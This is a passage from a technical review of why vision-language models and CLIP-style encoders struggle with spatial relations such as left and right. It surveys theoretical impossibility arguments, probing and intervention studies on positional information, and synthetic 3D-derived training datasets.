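| COCO, spatial | 47.0% | 46.1% | 50% | Kang and colleagues |
| Visual Genome, spatial | 47.1% | 47.2% | 50% | Kang and colleagues |

The gain disappears on the spatial tests. What'sUp includes a photograph of each pair of objects in each of four arrangements, so each caption is correct for one photograph, and a model that sees only the captions could not pass. NegCLIP's training also explains part of the failure. COCO captions rarely contain "left" or "right", so swapping their nouns seldom produces a negative caption that reverses a left-right relation.

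A missing incentive to learn relations cannot be the whole explanation. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou put the exact left-right reversal of each item into its batch, which should have supplied that incentive, but their models still scored 47 to 53%, where chance is 50%. The words "left" and "right" may be unusually hard for a text encoder to separate because people use them in nearly identical sentences. In the ten public encoders these researchers examined, the vectors for the two words had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97.

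### The argument that one shared space cannot hold everything

Kang and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that better training cannot fix a model like CLIP. They blame its basic design, which compares one pooled vector per image with one per caption.

For the sake of argument, they grant the model perfect encoders, free to place every image and caption wherever suits it best on a sphere of radius one. They also simplify the world. Object categories do not overlap, each has one representative picture, and there are no more categories than the space has dimensions. They then list what an ideal space would have to do:

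- **Content**: an image is closer to the names of the things it shows than to other names, and pictures of the same things in different layouts stay closer to each other than to pictures of other things.
- **Attribute binding**: a red car with a black ball gets a different vector from a black car with a red ball.
- **Spatial relations**: moving an object or changing a relation changes the vector, and pictures that share a relation are closer than pictures that don't.
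- **Negation**: "not a dog" is far from "a dog", while "not a dog" and "not a sofa" are closer to each other than "a dog" and "a sofa" are.

According to the abstract, no space can satisfy any two of these conditions, but the proofs show this only for content paired with each of the other three.

They begin with a picture of two objects, *x* and *y*. Kang and colleagues look for the vector with the greatest total similarity to the pictures of *x* and *y* alone, after subtracting its similarity to the pictures of everything else. In a space with many dimensions, the vectors of many unrelated objects roughly cancel when added together. The best position is then in the direction of the sum:

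*i*(*x*,*y*) = (*i*(*x*) + *i*(*y*)) / ‖*i*(*x*) + *i*(*y*)‖

The content condition requires the vector for a red car to stay close to the vectors for other cars, so it is the car vector plus a small step towards "red". Adding the vectors for a red car and a black ball gives the sum of car, ball, red and black. A black car and a red ball give exactly the same sum, so the space doesn't record which object is red.

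The sum contains no layout either, so a relation can only be a small adjustment to it. Consider three pictures of a dog and a sofa. In picture A, both are in the left half of the frame, with the dog left of the sofa. In picture B, both are still in the left half, but the dog is right of the sofa. In picture C, the dog is left of the sofa again, but both are in the right half. A shares a location with B and a relation with C, so its adjustment *e* should resemble both of theirs.

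Kang and colleagues choose each picture's adjustment to be as similar as possible to its true captions and as dissimilar as possible to its false ones. The captions are "dog on the left", "sofa on the left" and "dog left of sofa". The first two are true of B and false of C, and the third is the reverse. The adjustments for B and C are therefore exact opposites, so *e*(A)·*e*(B) = −*e*(A)·*e*(C), and moving A closer to either picture moves it away from the other.

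For negation, they argue that the vector for "not a dog" has to point in the opposite direction from the vector for "a dog". But reversing both vectors in a pair does not change the angle between them, so "not a dog" and "not a sofa" end up exactly as similar as "a dog" and "a sofa", when they should be more similar.

### Their proposed fix

As a remedy, Kang and colleagues keep CLIP frozen and compute the similarity between every word of the caption and every patch of the image, instead of comparing one caption vector with one image vector. The rows of the resulting grid follow word order, and the columns follow the positions of the patches. CLIP's own vectors for relation words such as "left of" add little except noise, so the rows for these words are replaced with fixed random patterns, one for each relation. A small convolutional network, trained on about 20,000 examples with hard negatives,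 then computes a score from the grid.

This raised the score on What'sUp from 30.5% to 63.7% and the score on the COCO spatial questions from 48.9% to 72.4%. The hard negatives alone do not explain the gain. When the team used their synthetic training set to fine-tune CLIP, or to train a small network on CLIP's pooled embeddings, What'sUp scores stayed at about 25%, although the fine-tuning seems to have changed only CLIP's final projection layers. Without the random patterns, one version's score fell from 62.6% to 48.6%.

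The COCO-trained version of the fix lowered accuracy at recognising flower species from 67.7% to 43.7%, and the system has to keep the full grid of patch vectors instead of one vector per image. The method also treats "behind" as a synonym of "above" and "in front of" as a synonym of "below". This often works in photographs, where distant things tend to appear higher up, but the method handles depth relations only by converting them into image-plane relations.

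### Objections to the proof

The proof assumes more than the four conditions require. It maximises total similarity, which makes "right half" the negative of "left half", and this causes the contradiction. Suppose instead that "left half", "right half", "dog left of sofa" and "sofa left of dog" each have their own direction, all at right angles, and each picture's adjustment is the sum of the two that apply. A then shares one direction with B and another with C, so it can resemble both without contradiction. A similar change works for attributes. Adding a small component specific to red cars, beyond those for "red" and "car", is enough to make the two pictures differ.

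Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) dispute this conclusion in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*. They train CLIP-style dual encoders from scratch with a contrastive loss on artificial scenes of up to two objects, where each object is a combination of values such as a colour and a shape. The test scenes contain only combinations absent from training. With 400 possible objects, the models became accurate at identifying which values belonged together once training covered about half of those objects. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage rose from 30 to 40%. The same models also recognised the individual values, so content and attribute binding can share one embedding space.

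Uselis and colleagues also find that the proof is partly right about CLIP. The vector for a two-object scene is close to the sum of two object vectors, as Kang and colleagues derived, but each object vector holds more than the sum of its attributes. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the contributions of the separate colours and shapes, a simple classifier could still identify the objects from the image vector 85% of the time. They argue that CLIP fails because it builds this extra component differently for each combination, which leaves the image and text encoders no shared rule for new ones. In the models that succeeded, the extra component behaved like a product of the attribute vectors, which works for combinations the model has never seen.

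These experiments concern attributes, and the main ones give both encoders lists of symbols instead of pictures, so they do not show that a dual encoder can learn "left of" from photographs. They still undermine the idea that the contrastive objective is the problem regardless of the data. In a small artificial world, many items in a batch probably share a colour or a shape. Wrong matches that closely resemble the right one would then be common, and the loss would reward pairing attributes with the right objects. Web captions rarely provide such similar alternatives.

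Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cite the impossibility result with approval, but their own measurements are hard to reconcile with its strict form. On simple photographs of two objects, a classifier trained on pooled embeddings could tell left from right for all ten encoders, which would be impossible if the encoders gave both arrangements the same vector.

### Does any of this reach text-generating models?

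The geometric argument does not apply directly to text-generating models, because it concerns one vector per image and a fixed similarity score, whereas these models usually work from the grid of patch features. Kang and colleagues accept that such models are more capable, but point out that most depend on a CLIP-like model as a component. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, report that these models represent the links between objects and their spatial relations through two concurrent mechanisms, one of them in the language model, a stage that has no counterpart in a dual encoder.

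The argument about incentives applies better to text-generating models, because an encoder pretrained without any reward for layout might pass on poor patch features. *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* attributes part of these models' spatial weakness to CLIP-style encoders, and part to flattening the patches into a single row. But the features must still carry some spatial information, because LLaVA-1.5-13B uses CLIP's image encoder and scores about twice as high as CLIP on What'sUp.

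Pyo and Chiang (2026) give the broadest recent statement of the view in *Where's the Chicken?*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. They argue that matching whole images to whole captions rewards a model for identifying what is present, with little reward for identifying where it is, and they favour pretraining that also rewards locating objects. They put equal weight on faults unrelated to the contrastive loss. The vectors for a patch's content are so much larger than the codes for its position that they obscure them, and models direct most of their attention to the text or to irrelevant parts of the picture.

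As a demonstration, Pyo and Chiang shuffled the visual tokens inside Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and found that it wrote nearly the same caption as before. This test has the same limitation as the 2022 tests with shuffled captions. Describing a picture in general terms rarely requires positions, so the model may have had information about position and not needed it. Pyo and Chiang also write that the weakness persists as models and datasets grow, but the 2026 results of Huang and colleagues show that this is out of date for left and right in the image.

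## The view that the relation is encoded but lost or never read

A model may score at chance on left and right because its image encoder never captured which object is on which side, or because a later step discarded that information or failed to use it. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou built tests to tell these causes apart in dual encoders. They found two distinct failures, both occurring after the encoder has computed its patch features.

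### Splitting an embedding with a mirror

Mirroring a photograph swaps left and right but leaves the objects recognisable. Let *z*(*I*) be the pooled embedding of photograph *I*, and *z*(*I*′) the pooled embedding of its mirror image. The method splits the embedding into two parts:

*z*⁺ = [*z*(*I*) + *z*(*I*′)] / 2

*z*⁻ = [*z*(*I*) − *z*(*I*′)] / 2

The part *z*⁺ is the same for the photograph and its mirror image, while *z*⁻ changes sign. The photograph's embedding is therefore *z*⁺ + *z*⁻, and the mirror image's is *z*⁺ − *z*⁻.

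A dual encoder scores a caption by the dot product of its vector *t* with the image's vector. Suppose *z*⁺ contributes 0.30 to this score and *z*⁻ contributes 0.02. The photograph then scores 0.32 and its mirror image 0.28. In general,

*t*·*z*(*I*) − *t*·*z*(*I*′) = 2 *t*·*z*⁻

so *z*⁺ cancels out. The same is true of a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's vectors to see what it can recover from them. A probe that receives only *z*⁺ has to give a photograph and its mirror image the same answer. It is right about exactly one of them, so it scores exactly 50%. If the pooled embedding distinguishes an arrangement from its mirror image at all, the difference has to be in *z*⁻.

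### Present in the embedding, out of the captions' reach

The researchers applied this to ten public encoders, including several versions of CLIP and of Google's SigLIP 2. On What'sUp photographs, a probe on *z*⁻ told left from right with 77 to 99% accuracy, compared with 65 to 94% for a probe on the whole pooled embedding. Removing *z*⁺ probably helps because *z*⁺ contains differences between objects and backgrounds that the probe would otherwise have to learn to ignore.

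Ordinary image-caption scoring recovered none of this. In one test, encoders scored each photograph and its mirror image against a caption such as "a mug to the left of a chair". Some encoders tend to score the unflipped photograph higher whatever the caption says. DFN-B, for example, ranked the original first 63% of the time with the right caption and 62% with the opposite one. After Mostajabdaveh and Zhou corrected for this bias, all ten encoders were at chance, with scores of 47 to 51%. They call this an access failure, because the information is in the pooled embedding but can't be retrieved by matching it with captions.

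One direction in the embedding space separates "left" images from "right" images, and another separates "left" captions from "right" captions. In all ten encoders, these directions are nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.08. Moving an object from left to right therefore changes the image vector but barely affects how well it matches either caption.

Rewording the captions hardly helps. The best of 22 pairs of phrasings scored 48 to 56%, and a search through a million captions left nine of the ten encoders near chance. For the tenth, ConvNeXt-CLIP, the search found a pair that scored about 68% on new photographs. Suitable directions exist among the main dimensions along which captions vary, and the best would score 69 to 97%, but ordinary sentences about left and right don't point in those directions.

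High probe scores on What'sUp may overstate what these embeddings contain. Only one object moves in each matched pair of photographs, so a probe might succeed by detecting which side of the frame has something in it, even if the embedding does not record which object is left of which.

### Lost in pooling

A second set of pictures rules out that possibility. The researchers cut two objects out of COCO photographs, pasted them onto a plain background and rotated their arrangement in quarter turns, keeping each object upright. Object A appears to the right of B, then below it, to its left and above it. The "left" and "right" pictures use the same two positions and differ only in which object is in each.

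On 300 such sets, the pooled embedding indicated with 99.8 to 100% accuracy whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but it did not indicate their order. A probe for left versus right scored 46 to 59%, with nine of the ten encoders at chance and a faint signal in RN50-CLIP. More flexible classifiers did no better, although they easily detected a planted artificial signal of the same strength. The patch features of the same pictures identified all four directions with 81 to 99% accuracy. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou call this a pooling failure.

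Results on crowded photographs resemble those on the composites more than those on What'sUp. On left-right items from VSR, a probe on the pooled embedding performed at chance, even when the researchers kept only common pairs of objects, while patch features still gave 72 to 75%. Pooling is therefore probably the more serious problem for everyday pictures, and the access failure applies mainly to tidy scenes with two objects.

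| Test | Chance | Ordinary scoring | Probe on pooled embedding | Readout from patch features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, left or right | 50% | 47–51% | 65–94% | 89–99% |
| Composites, four directions | 25% | 25–31% | 48–51% | 81–99% |
| VSR, left or right, common pairs | 50% | – | 48–54% | 72–75% |

The 48 to 51% on the composites is what a reader would get by identifying the axis and then guessing.

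### A readout that needs no training

The last column of the table comes from a formula with no learned parameters, which the researchers call a spatial moment. Let patch *j* have feature *p*ⱼ and horizontal position *x*ⱼ, running from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. For each image of *N* patches, the system stores one extra vector, which it then rescales to length one:

*X* = (1/*N*) Σⱼ *x*ⱼ *p*ⱼ

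The dot product of *X* with the text vector for "a photo of a dog" is positive when the patches that match "dog" are mostly on the right, and negative when they are mostly on the left. For the query "a dog left of a sofa", the system takes the dot product of *X* with *t*(sofa) − *t*(dog), which grows as the sofa lies further to the right of the dog. For "right of", the two text vectors swap places. A second vector, built from vertical positions, handles "above" and "below". The system multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the ordinary score. Since "left" and "right" now only determine a sign, it no longer matters that their text vectors are almost the same.

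The patch features have to be comparable with text vectors. Applying CLIP's final projection to each patch gave 13% accuracy on left and right in What'sUp, far below chance. This is probably because the last attention layer makes background patches match an object's name better than the object's own patches do. Working backwards from the encoder's own pooling step gave 77% on the same images.

For the main test, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched 118,287 COCO images with queries about left and right. They compared each correct image with images of the same two kinds of object in reversed positions. Pairwise accuracy rose from 51–53% to 81–96%. With 21 candidates, the correct image ranked first 37–75% of the time, up from about 5%, which is chance.

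These figures assume that someone has already broken the query into object, relation and object. When a language model rephrased the queries freely, an automatic parser recovered those parts from only 37% of the left-right queries, and average accuracy fell from 87% to 63%. In ordinary captions for 5,000 COCO images, the parser found a relation only 6.5% of the time, and found "left" or "right" only twice. For the captions where it found a relation, adding the readout lowered the rate at which the correct image ranked first from 29–53% to 19–30%, because the spatial term can outweigh the match between objects and words. The method also gives each object name a single average position, so it works poorly in a room with several chairs.

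It is also debatable whether the readout finds a relation or constructs one. The patches show where the dog-like and sofa-like regions are, and the formula compares their positions. It may be more accurate to say that contrastive encoders preserve the locations of objects, from which "left of" is easy to compute. Learning to compute it was harder. Small attention modules trained to read the relation from patch features scored 98–100% on new composites, but nearly all of them fell to 45–59% on What'sUp photographs.

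### The same loss in the sentence vector

Even if the image vector were perfect, the text vector would still have to change when the relation changes. Garg and Shani (2026) tested this in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, using captions of up to five short sentences built from Visual Genome annotations. They edited one concept at a time, for example changing "on" to "beneath" or "red" to "blue".

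They trained a linear probe only on unedited captions to predict the concept from CLIP's sentence vector, then tested it on edited captions. Their measure, EICS (Evaluation-Invariant Concept Stability), is the share of edited captions for which the probe predicts the new concept, minus the share expected by chance. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on plain word counts, which don't capture grammar but do change when "beneath" replaces "on".

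CLIP's vector scored 0.312 for colours and the word-count baseline scored 0.332, so CLIP kept 94% of the baseline's signal. For spatial relations the scores were 0.070 and 0.372, so it kept 19%. The probe named the new relation correctly 13% of the time from CLIP's vector and 43% of the time from word counts, compared with 6% for guessing.

The relation is lost when the encoder condenses the caption into one vector. The probe was right 99% of the time at the relation word itself, but a high score is expected there because the vector at "beneath" should identify the word "beneath". In a stricter test, Garg and Shani swapped the two objects without changing any words, as in "cat on mat" and "mat on cat". A probe on the sentence vector could tell the original from the swapped version 57% of the time, and part of that small margin over chance may come from one version being more plausible.

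The 19% is partly due to the difficulty of encoding five sentences in one vector. When the caption contained only the edited sentence, CLIP kept 52% of the baseline's signal for relations and 98% for colours. The gap between relations and colours therefore remains for captions of the length people usually write, but it is much smaller.

### Whether text-generating models use the positions they receive

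A text-generating model usually receives the whole grid of patch features, so it avoids the pooling step, but it may still fail to use the positions in that grid. A successful probe shows that information is decodable, meaning that a classifier can be trained to recover it. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to alter it inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

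In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) shuffled the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B after the encoder and connector had processed them, and accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by only 0.2 to 2.7 points. On the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench, it fell from 56.6% to 56.3%. They suggest that the language model treats the image as an unordered bag of tokens because visual vectors are 10 to 1,000 times as long as word vectors. On their account, the model learns to attend less to these oversized vectors, which also weakens the influence of their position codes.

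To test this, they retrained the model with the visual vectors scaled to the size of word vectors. Accuracy on a synthetic test of coloured shapes rose from 56.6% to 59.3%, and to 64.8% when they also supplied features from the encoder's middle layers. The gains were modest, and accuracy on relative positions was still only 41 to 51%, so vector size may be part of the problem but can't be most of it.

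The shuffling result is also easy to misread because the encoder adds position codes before the shuffle, so each vector can still carry a record of where its patch came from. Many of the benchmark questions can also be answered without knowing the layout. In the 2026 version of their paper, Qi and colleagues found that shuffling sharply lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a synthetic test without such shortcuts (noted in Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*).

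Two studies of newer models indicate that the language model relies on the encoder's position information. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, gave five models images of three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square beside a named one. A probe trained on the objects' visual tokens distinguished left, middle and right almost perfectly. It also gave the matching answer on the empty background above and below each object, so the position information extends over whole vertical strips of the image.

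They then swapped the left and right strips with those of a second picture, chosen so that the colours stayed in place and only the record of position changed. The models now named the square on the wrong side. Swapping only the squares' tokens did not reliably have this effect, so the models use the background too. When the researchers erased the encoder's record of position, accuracy dropped sharply but stayed above chance, because the middle layers of the language model computed their own ordering, which is the backup mechanism in the paper's title.

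Cui, Yang and colleagues made a more precise change by mirroring only the horizontal position codes inside the encoder, so that each patch kept its pixels but carried the code of its mirror position. If a model takes left and right from these codes, it should answer as though the photograph were flipped. On 383 left-right questions from CV-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the flipped photograph's answer 93% of the time, Qwen3-VL-4B 90% and InternVL3-2B 84%. Mirroring the position codes on the language model's side changed at most 2.8% of the answers that had correctly followed a real flip.

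When there are only two possible answers, any disruption that changes the model's answer looks like a reversal, and shifting the codes by half the picture's width changed about 80% of those answers. What'sUp is a fairer test because it offers four answers. Mirroring the codes moved 72 to 95% of its left-right answers to the opposite side. Randomly scrambling the codes mostly did not move the Qwen models' answers to the opposite side, so disruption alone doesn't explain the direction of the change.

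### Why models that use position still make mistakes

These results count against the strongest form of the view, that the language model never reads the layout, but they fit a weaker form, that it reads the layout unreliably. Cui, Yang and colleagues swapped the two objects in each question, which reverses the correct answer. In 64 to 93% of the cases that a model had got wrong, it gave the same relation again. For example, a model might say both that the mug is left of the laptop and that the laptop is left of the mug. The test doesn't show whether the model is failing to connect the relation to the right object, failing to find one of the objects, or ignoring the second object and reporting where the first lies in the frame.

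*Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that models' wrong answers often coincided with attention to irrelevant objects in the image. The paper's method, AdaptVis, sharpens a model's attention when the model is confident and spreads it more widely when it isn't. Without any training, this raised scores on tests such as What'sUp and VSR by up to 50 points. *Attention in Space* (2026) reports that only a few of a model's attention heads, the units that control how much tokens influence one another, specialise in spatial tasks. Disabling these heads lowers accuracy, and strengthening them raises it.

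Strengthening a model's encoding of position can also correct its errors. Cui, Prakash and colleagues added the directions their probes had learned for different positions to every visual token of photographs from COCO. Accuracy rose from 53% to 72% for Gemma-3-4B and from 60% to 82% for Qwen2-VL-2B. This corrected 40% and 54% of the models' errors, while adding random directions corrected 10% and 13%. The team chose the strength of the added directions separately for each question to get these results, but accuracy still improved when they fixed the strength in advance using other data.

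The same addition went to every patch, so it could not have given the models any information about where things were. It must have changed how they used the position information they already had, which is good evidence that they had encoded this information for many of the pictures they got wrong. However, both models are small, with 4 and 2 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL was already near its ceiling on these photographs, so there was little to correct.

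### What this implies for data and objectives

For dual encoders, this view predicts that better captions alone will achieve little, because the information is lost after the stage that captions would improve. The failed attempts by Mostajabdaveh and Zhou to train CLIP on relational captions are consistent with this prediction. A new objective would have to change what information pooling preserves and align the image and text directions, or the system would have to compare captions with patches directly.

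The contrastive objective also looks less harmful than its critics suggest. It may do little to make an encoder learn relations, but it doesn't erase the locations of objects from the patch features. The position codes supply location from the start, so training only has to preserve it.

On this view, training data is more promising for text-generating models. If the encoder already supplies positions, spatial question-answer data mainly has to teach the language model to read them, and a moderate amount might be enough. Cui, Yang and colleagues found an example in SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fine-tuned on spatial tasks. Combining its language model with the original encoder preserved the whole gain on CV-Bench's relation questions, while combining its encoder with the original language model gave a score 4 points below the original model's. This is only one model, but the result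 would explain how Ogezi and Shi could improve a small model so much with questions alone.

Most of this evidence concerns relations in the image plane. Mirroring an image doesn't swap front and back, so the *z*⁻ test can't be used for depth. Amplifying the position directions corrected 53 to 68% of errors on additional What'sUp relations, including "in front of" and "behind". However, objects further away often appear higher in a photograph, so information about height in the image might be enough to correct errors on those two relations. None of these experiments found that the patch features encode distance in metres or the view from another position.

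## The view that geometry has to be put into the data

A caption may mention that a lamp stands behind a mug, but it almost never gives the distance between them, the lens that took the picture or the view from the other side. *SpatialVLM* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) hypothesizes that vision-language models are spatially weak because the captioned images available at scale contain too little spatial information, and that their architecture is adequate. More diligent annotators would not solve the problem, because few people can judge from a photograph that two chairs are 1.3 metres apart. *SpatialVLM* therefore calculates the missing geometry and turns it into spatial question-answer data.

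Later projects also put geometry into the training data, but by different methods. *SpatialForge* (2026) derives 10 million question-answer pairs from 2 million ordinary images, with no 3D scans and no change to the model. *From Flatland to Space* (2025) takes its answers from scanned 3D scenes, although the trained model still receives only images. *SpatialRGPT* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) changes both the data and the architecture, adding a module that feeds depth to the model, so its results are weaker evidence that data alone would be enough.

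### From a photograph to a question

The SpatialVLM pipeline first uses a CLIP-based classifier to discard unsuitable pictures, such as product shots and screenshots. Other networks then find the objects, outline their pixels and describe each one in up to six words. A description like "cake shaped like a house" is less ambiguous than "cake" when a picture contains several cakes. The pipeline extends or drops any description that could still fit more than one object.

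The next step is to estimate depth and the camera's properties. One network predicts the distance to every pixel in metres. The pipeline also has to correct for the camera's tilt, or a floor photographed from above would come out as a slope. SpatialVLM does this by finding a horizontal surface, such as a floor or tabletop, and rotating the coordinates to match it. *InternSpatial* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses WildCamera to estimate the focal length, PerspectiveFields the tilt and Metric3Dv2 the depth.

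The pipeline uses these estimates to convert each pixel to a 3D point. Every object becomes a cluster of points with a box around it, and simple rules compare the boxes to find which object is higher, wider or farther away, and by how much. The results fill the blanks in question templates such as "How far is [A] from [B]?". SpatialVLM has 38 question types, each with about 20 wordings for the question and 10 for the answer, and it rounds numbers roughly as a person would. From 10 million images it produced 2 billion question-answer pairs, half of which ask for a quantity. The model then trains only on the pictures, questions and answers, without the depth maps or 3D points.

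### What a wrong focal length does

The lifting step uses the geometry of a pinhole camera. For a pixel in column *u*, the sideways position in metres is

*X* = (*u* − *c*)*Z*/*f*

where *c* is the column at the optical centre of the picture, *Z* is the depth in metres and *f* is the focal length in pixels.

Suppose a mug and a lamp are both 2 metres away and 400 pixels apart. Subtracting their positions cancels *c* and leaves a distance of 400 × 2/*f*. If the true focal length is 800, they are 1.0 metre apart. If the pipeline assumes 1,000, the answer in the training data is 0.8 metres. Errors can compound. If the depth network also places both objects at 1.8 metres, the answer drops to 0.72 metres.

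The wrong focal length doesn't change which of two objects is further left, because it scales both sideways positions by the same factor. It doesn't change which is nearer either, since that depends only on *Z*.

If a pipeline computes left and right from 3D coordinates, a depth error can reverse the relation between two objects at different depths. With a focal length of 800 pixels, an object 100 pixels right of centre and 1 metre away has an *X* of 0.125 metres. Another object, 60 pixels right of centre and 3 metres away, has an *X* of 0.225 metres, so it is farther right in the room but farther left in the picture. If the depth network estimates the second object's distance as 1.5 metres, its *X* falls to about 0.11 metres, which wrongly places it to the left of the first. 2D positions are a safer basis for relations in the image plane.

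Deng and colleagues largely avoid asking for distances in single photographs. Their single-image questions cover which object is farther left, higher, nearer or bigger, whether an object exists, and how many there are. They also removed numerical size and distance questions from their test because they consider them severely under-constrained without depth or camera data, even for human annotators. They disagree here with Chen and colleagues, who consider distance in metres the main contribution of their own data.

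### What SpatialVLM learned

Chen and colleagues tested their hypothesis by comparing SpatialVLM with PaLM 2-E. PaLM 2-E is a good baseline because it has the same architecture and training procedure but did not train on the spatial questions, which made up 5% of SpatialVLM's training tokens. On 331 questions about spatial relations with human-annotated answers, PaLM 2-E scored 50.4% and SpatialVLM scored 75.2%.

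The result for quantities was much weaker. On 215 questions, the share of answers between half and twice the annotators' figure rose from 33.9% to 37.2%, a difference of about seven questions. SpatialVLM also gave a number more often, 99.0% of the time against 88.8%. If all these percentages are shares of the full 215 questions, about 38% of the numerical answers were in range for both models. The experiment therefore supports the claim that data can teach relations but provides almost no evidence that this data taught the model to estimate distance.

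SpatialVLM may not have needed 3D geometry even for relations. LLaVA-1.5 scored 71.3% without any of this data, and the four-point gap is within sampling error. Chen and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5 benefited from training on bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark where objects are in a picture. They add, without giving figures, that it did well on two-dimensional relations but worse than SpatialVLM on three-dimensional ones.

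They also tested whether the image encoder limits what such data can teach, by continuing training from the same checkpoint with the encoder either frozen or trainable. With the trainable encoder, 8.4% of estimates were within 10% of the annotators' figure, compared with 5.6% with the frozen one, a difference of only about six questions. They suspect that contrastive or classification pretraining loses fine spatial detail, which would mean that the pretraining objective matters as well as the new data.

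Another experiment suggested that noise in the training answers does little harm. The team took accurate distances from a robot's depth camera, added random errors at three strengths, and trained a model on each version. The share of estimates in range was 59.0% without added noise and 61.1% with the most noise. But random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, whereas a model trained on data from a depth network that always places distant buildings too near will learn the same mistake. Chen and colleagues found signs of this in SpatialVLM, which did well on objects 1 to 10 metres from the camera, the distances at which their depth estimator was reliable.

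### Where the answers come from

**Estimated depth** works on almost any photograph, but the results can be very inaccurate. In *GRAID*, Elmaaroufi, Lai and colleagues (2025) had people check 250 question-answer pairs from OpenSpaces, a dataset made with a community re-implementation of SpatialVLM. The reviewers judged 144 of the answers (57.6%) wrong. The paper's abstract gives 57.6% as the share that passed, but the detailed count shows that it is the share that failed. One answer puts a clock tower and a bus 61 centimetres apart. Google has not released the original SpatialVLM data, and its error rate could be quite different.

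Automatic labels can be better than this. *SpaceVista* (Sun, Lang et al., 2026) used videos with known camera parameters and estimated the depth. About 83% of a small sample of the data was accurate when checked by hand.

**Two-dimensional boxes** avoid the 3D estimates. In GRAID, one object is to the right of another if its box starts beyond the other's right edge. GRAID applied rules of this kind to three collections of driving scenes and produced more than 8.5 million question-answer pairs. Four people examined 317 of them and found no problem with 91.16%. That figure is somewhat favourable because human annotators supplied the boxes, which avoided the errors an automatic detector would add.

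The drawback of flat boxes is that they contain no distances. Some versions of GRAID add a depth network, but only to generate questions about which object is closer, and they can skip pairs whose estimated distances are too similar. Elmaaroufi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 11B on the driving questions and tested it on BLINK, a collection of basic visual tasks. Accuracy rose from 36.4% to 67.1% on spatial relations and from 10.5% to 51.6% on relative depth. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. The original model scored below that, probably because it often failed to give usable answers. The depth score after training is close to chance, so it doesn't clearly show that the model can judge depth.

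**Scanned scenes** supply measured geometry and known camera positions, so they can support questions about distances in metres and about multiple views. Most of the 2.5 million multi-view pairs in *InternSpatial* come from scans and 3D object models. After training on the whole dataset, InternVL2.5-8B improved on VSI-Bench from 32.9 to 40.9 for absolute distance and from 45.1 to 63.1 for object size. These gains are better evidence that models can learn quantities from data than SpatialVLM's results are, although VSI-Bench also uses scanned rooms and *InternSpatial* reports no control trained on as many non-spatial questions.

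The main drawback of scans is that they cover a narrow range of places, and collecting more is expensive. The 7 million questions in *From Flatland to Space* come from only about 4,500 video scenes, according to Sun and colleagues, which is more than 1,500 questions per scene. RoboSpatial, a dataset for robots, has 3 million annotated relations from 5,000 scans, according to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

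Simulators give the exact position of every object and camera, so none has to be estimated. RoboPoint, for example, generates training data from simulated scenes, and the resulting model also works on real robots. Chen and colleagues chose real photographs instead because simulated scenes contain only the objects and arrangements that someone has built.

Models are usually checked against human labels, but people are too slow to label millions of questions and are imprecise about distance. Chen and colleagues note that people tend to round an estimate of 0.8 metres up to 1 metre, and that annotators do not always agree. A model can therefore be marked wrong on a strict test because its answer is more precise than the human label.

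### Measured geometry can still teach the wrong thing

A scan of a room includes objects that are hidden in some frames. If a pipeline generates a question about a chair hidden behind a wardrobe, the answer is correct for the room but impossible to get from the picture. *OpenSpatial* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such details matter. Its pipeline gives each object a full 3D box, projects the box into each frame, and uses the depth map to check whether enough of the object is visible. It also skips measurement questions when the scale of a scene is unknown.

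They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 200,000 samples from the same collection of scanned rooms, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They tested the models on BLINK, VSI-Bench, the three-dimensional part of CV-Bench, and All-Angles, whose questions cover several views of a scene.

| Training data | BLINK | All-Angles | VSI-Bench | CV-Bench, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 55.3 | 50.1 | 36.0 | 73.8 |
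| Full boxes, hidden objects removed | 60.3 | 53.2 | 41.7 | 89.9 |
| Visible points instead of full boxes | 57.2 | 49.7 | 37.2 | 83.7 |
| Full boxes, hidden objects kept | 56.6 | 47.0 | 32.1 | 78.2 |

Keeping hidden objects in the training data eliminated most of the benefit and left the model worse on two tests than it was before training. The geometry was just as accurate, so the damage came from questions whose answers were not visible. Using only an object's visible points also hurt, because a sofa half hidden by a table then seems shorter than it is. Both errors are systematic, which may explain why they did harm when the random noise in Chen and colleagues' experiment did not.

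Careful processing also seems to make estimated geometry useful. Liu and colleagues built another 200,000 samples from web material alone, with 3D boxes produced automatically by their pipeline. Training on these samples raised the same model's scores to 62.2 on BLINK and 87.9 on the CV-Bench questions, close to the results with scanned rooms. Estimated geometry therefore doesn't have to have the high error rate found in OpenSpaces.

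### What existing datasets cover

*Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2026) surveys 28 training datasets and collections. Most use single views, and the most common frame of reference is the viewer's own. Only four include a top-down map of the scene. Most of the datasets cover small objects, tabletops and rooms, and most reuse existing image collections.

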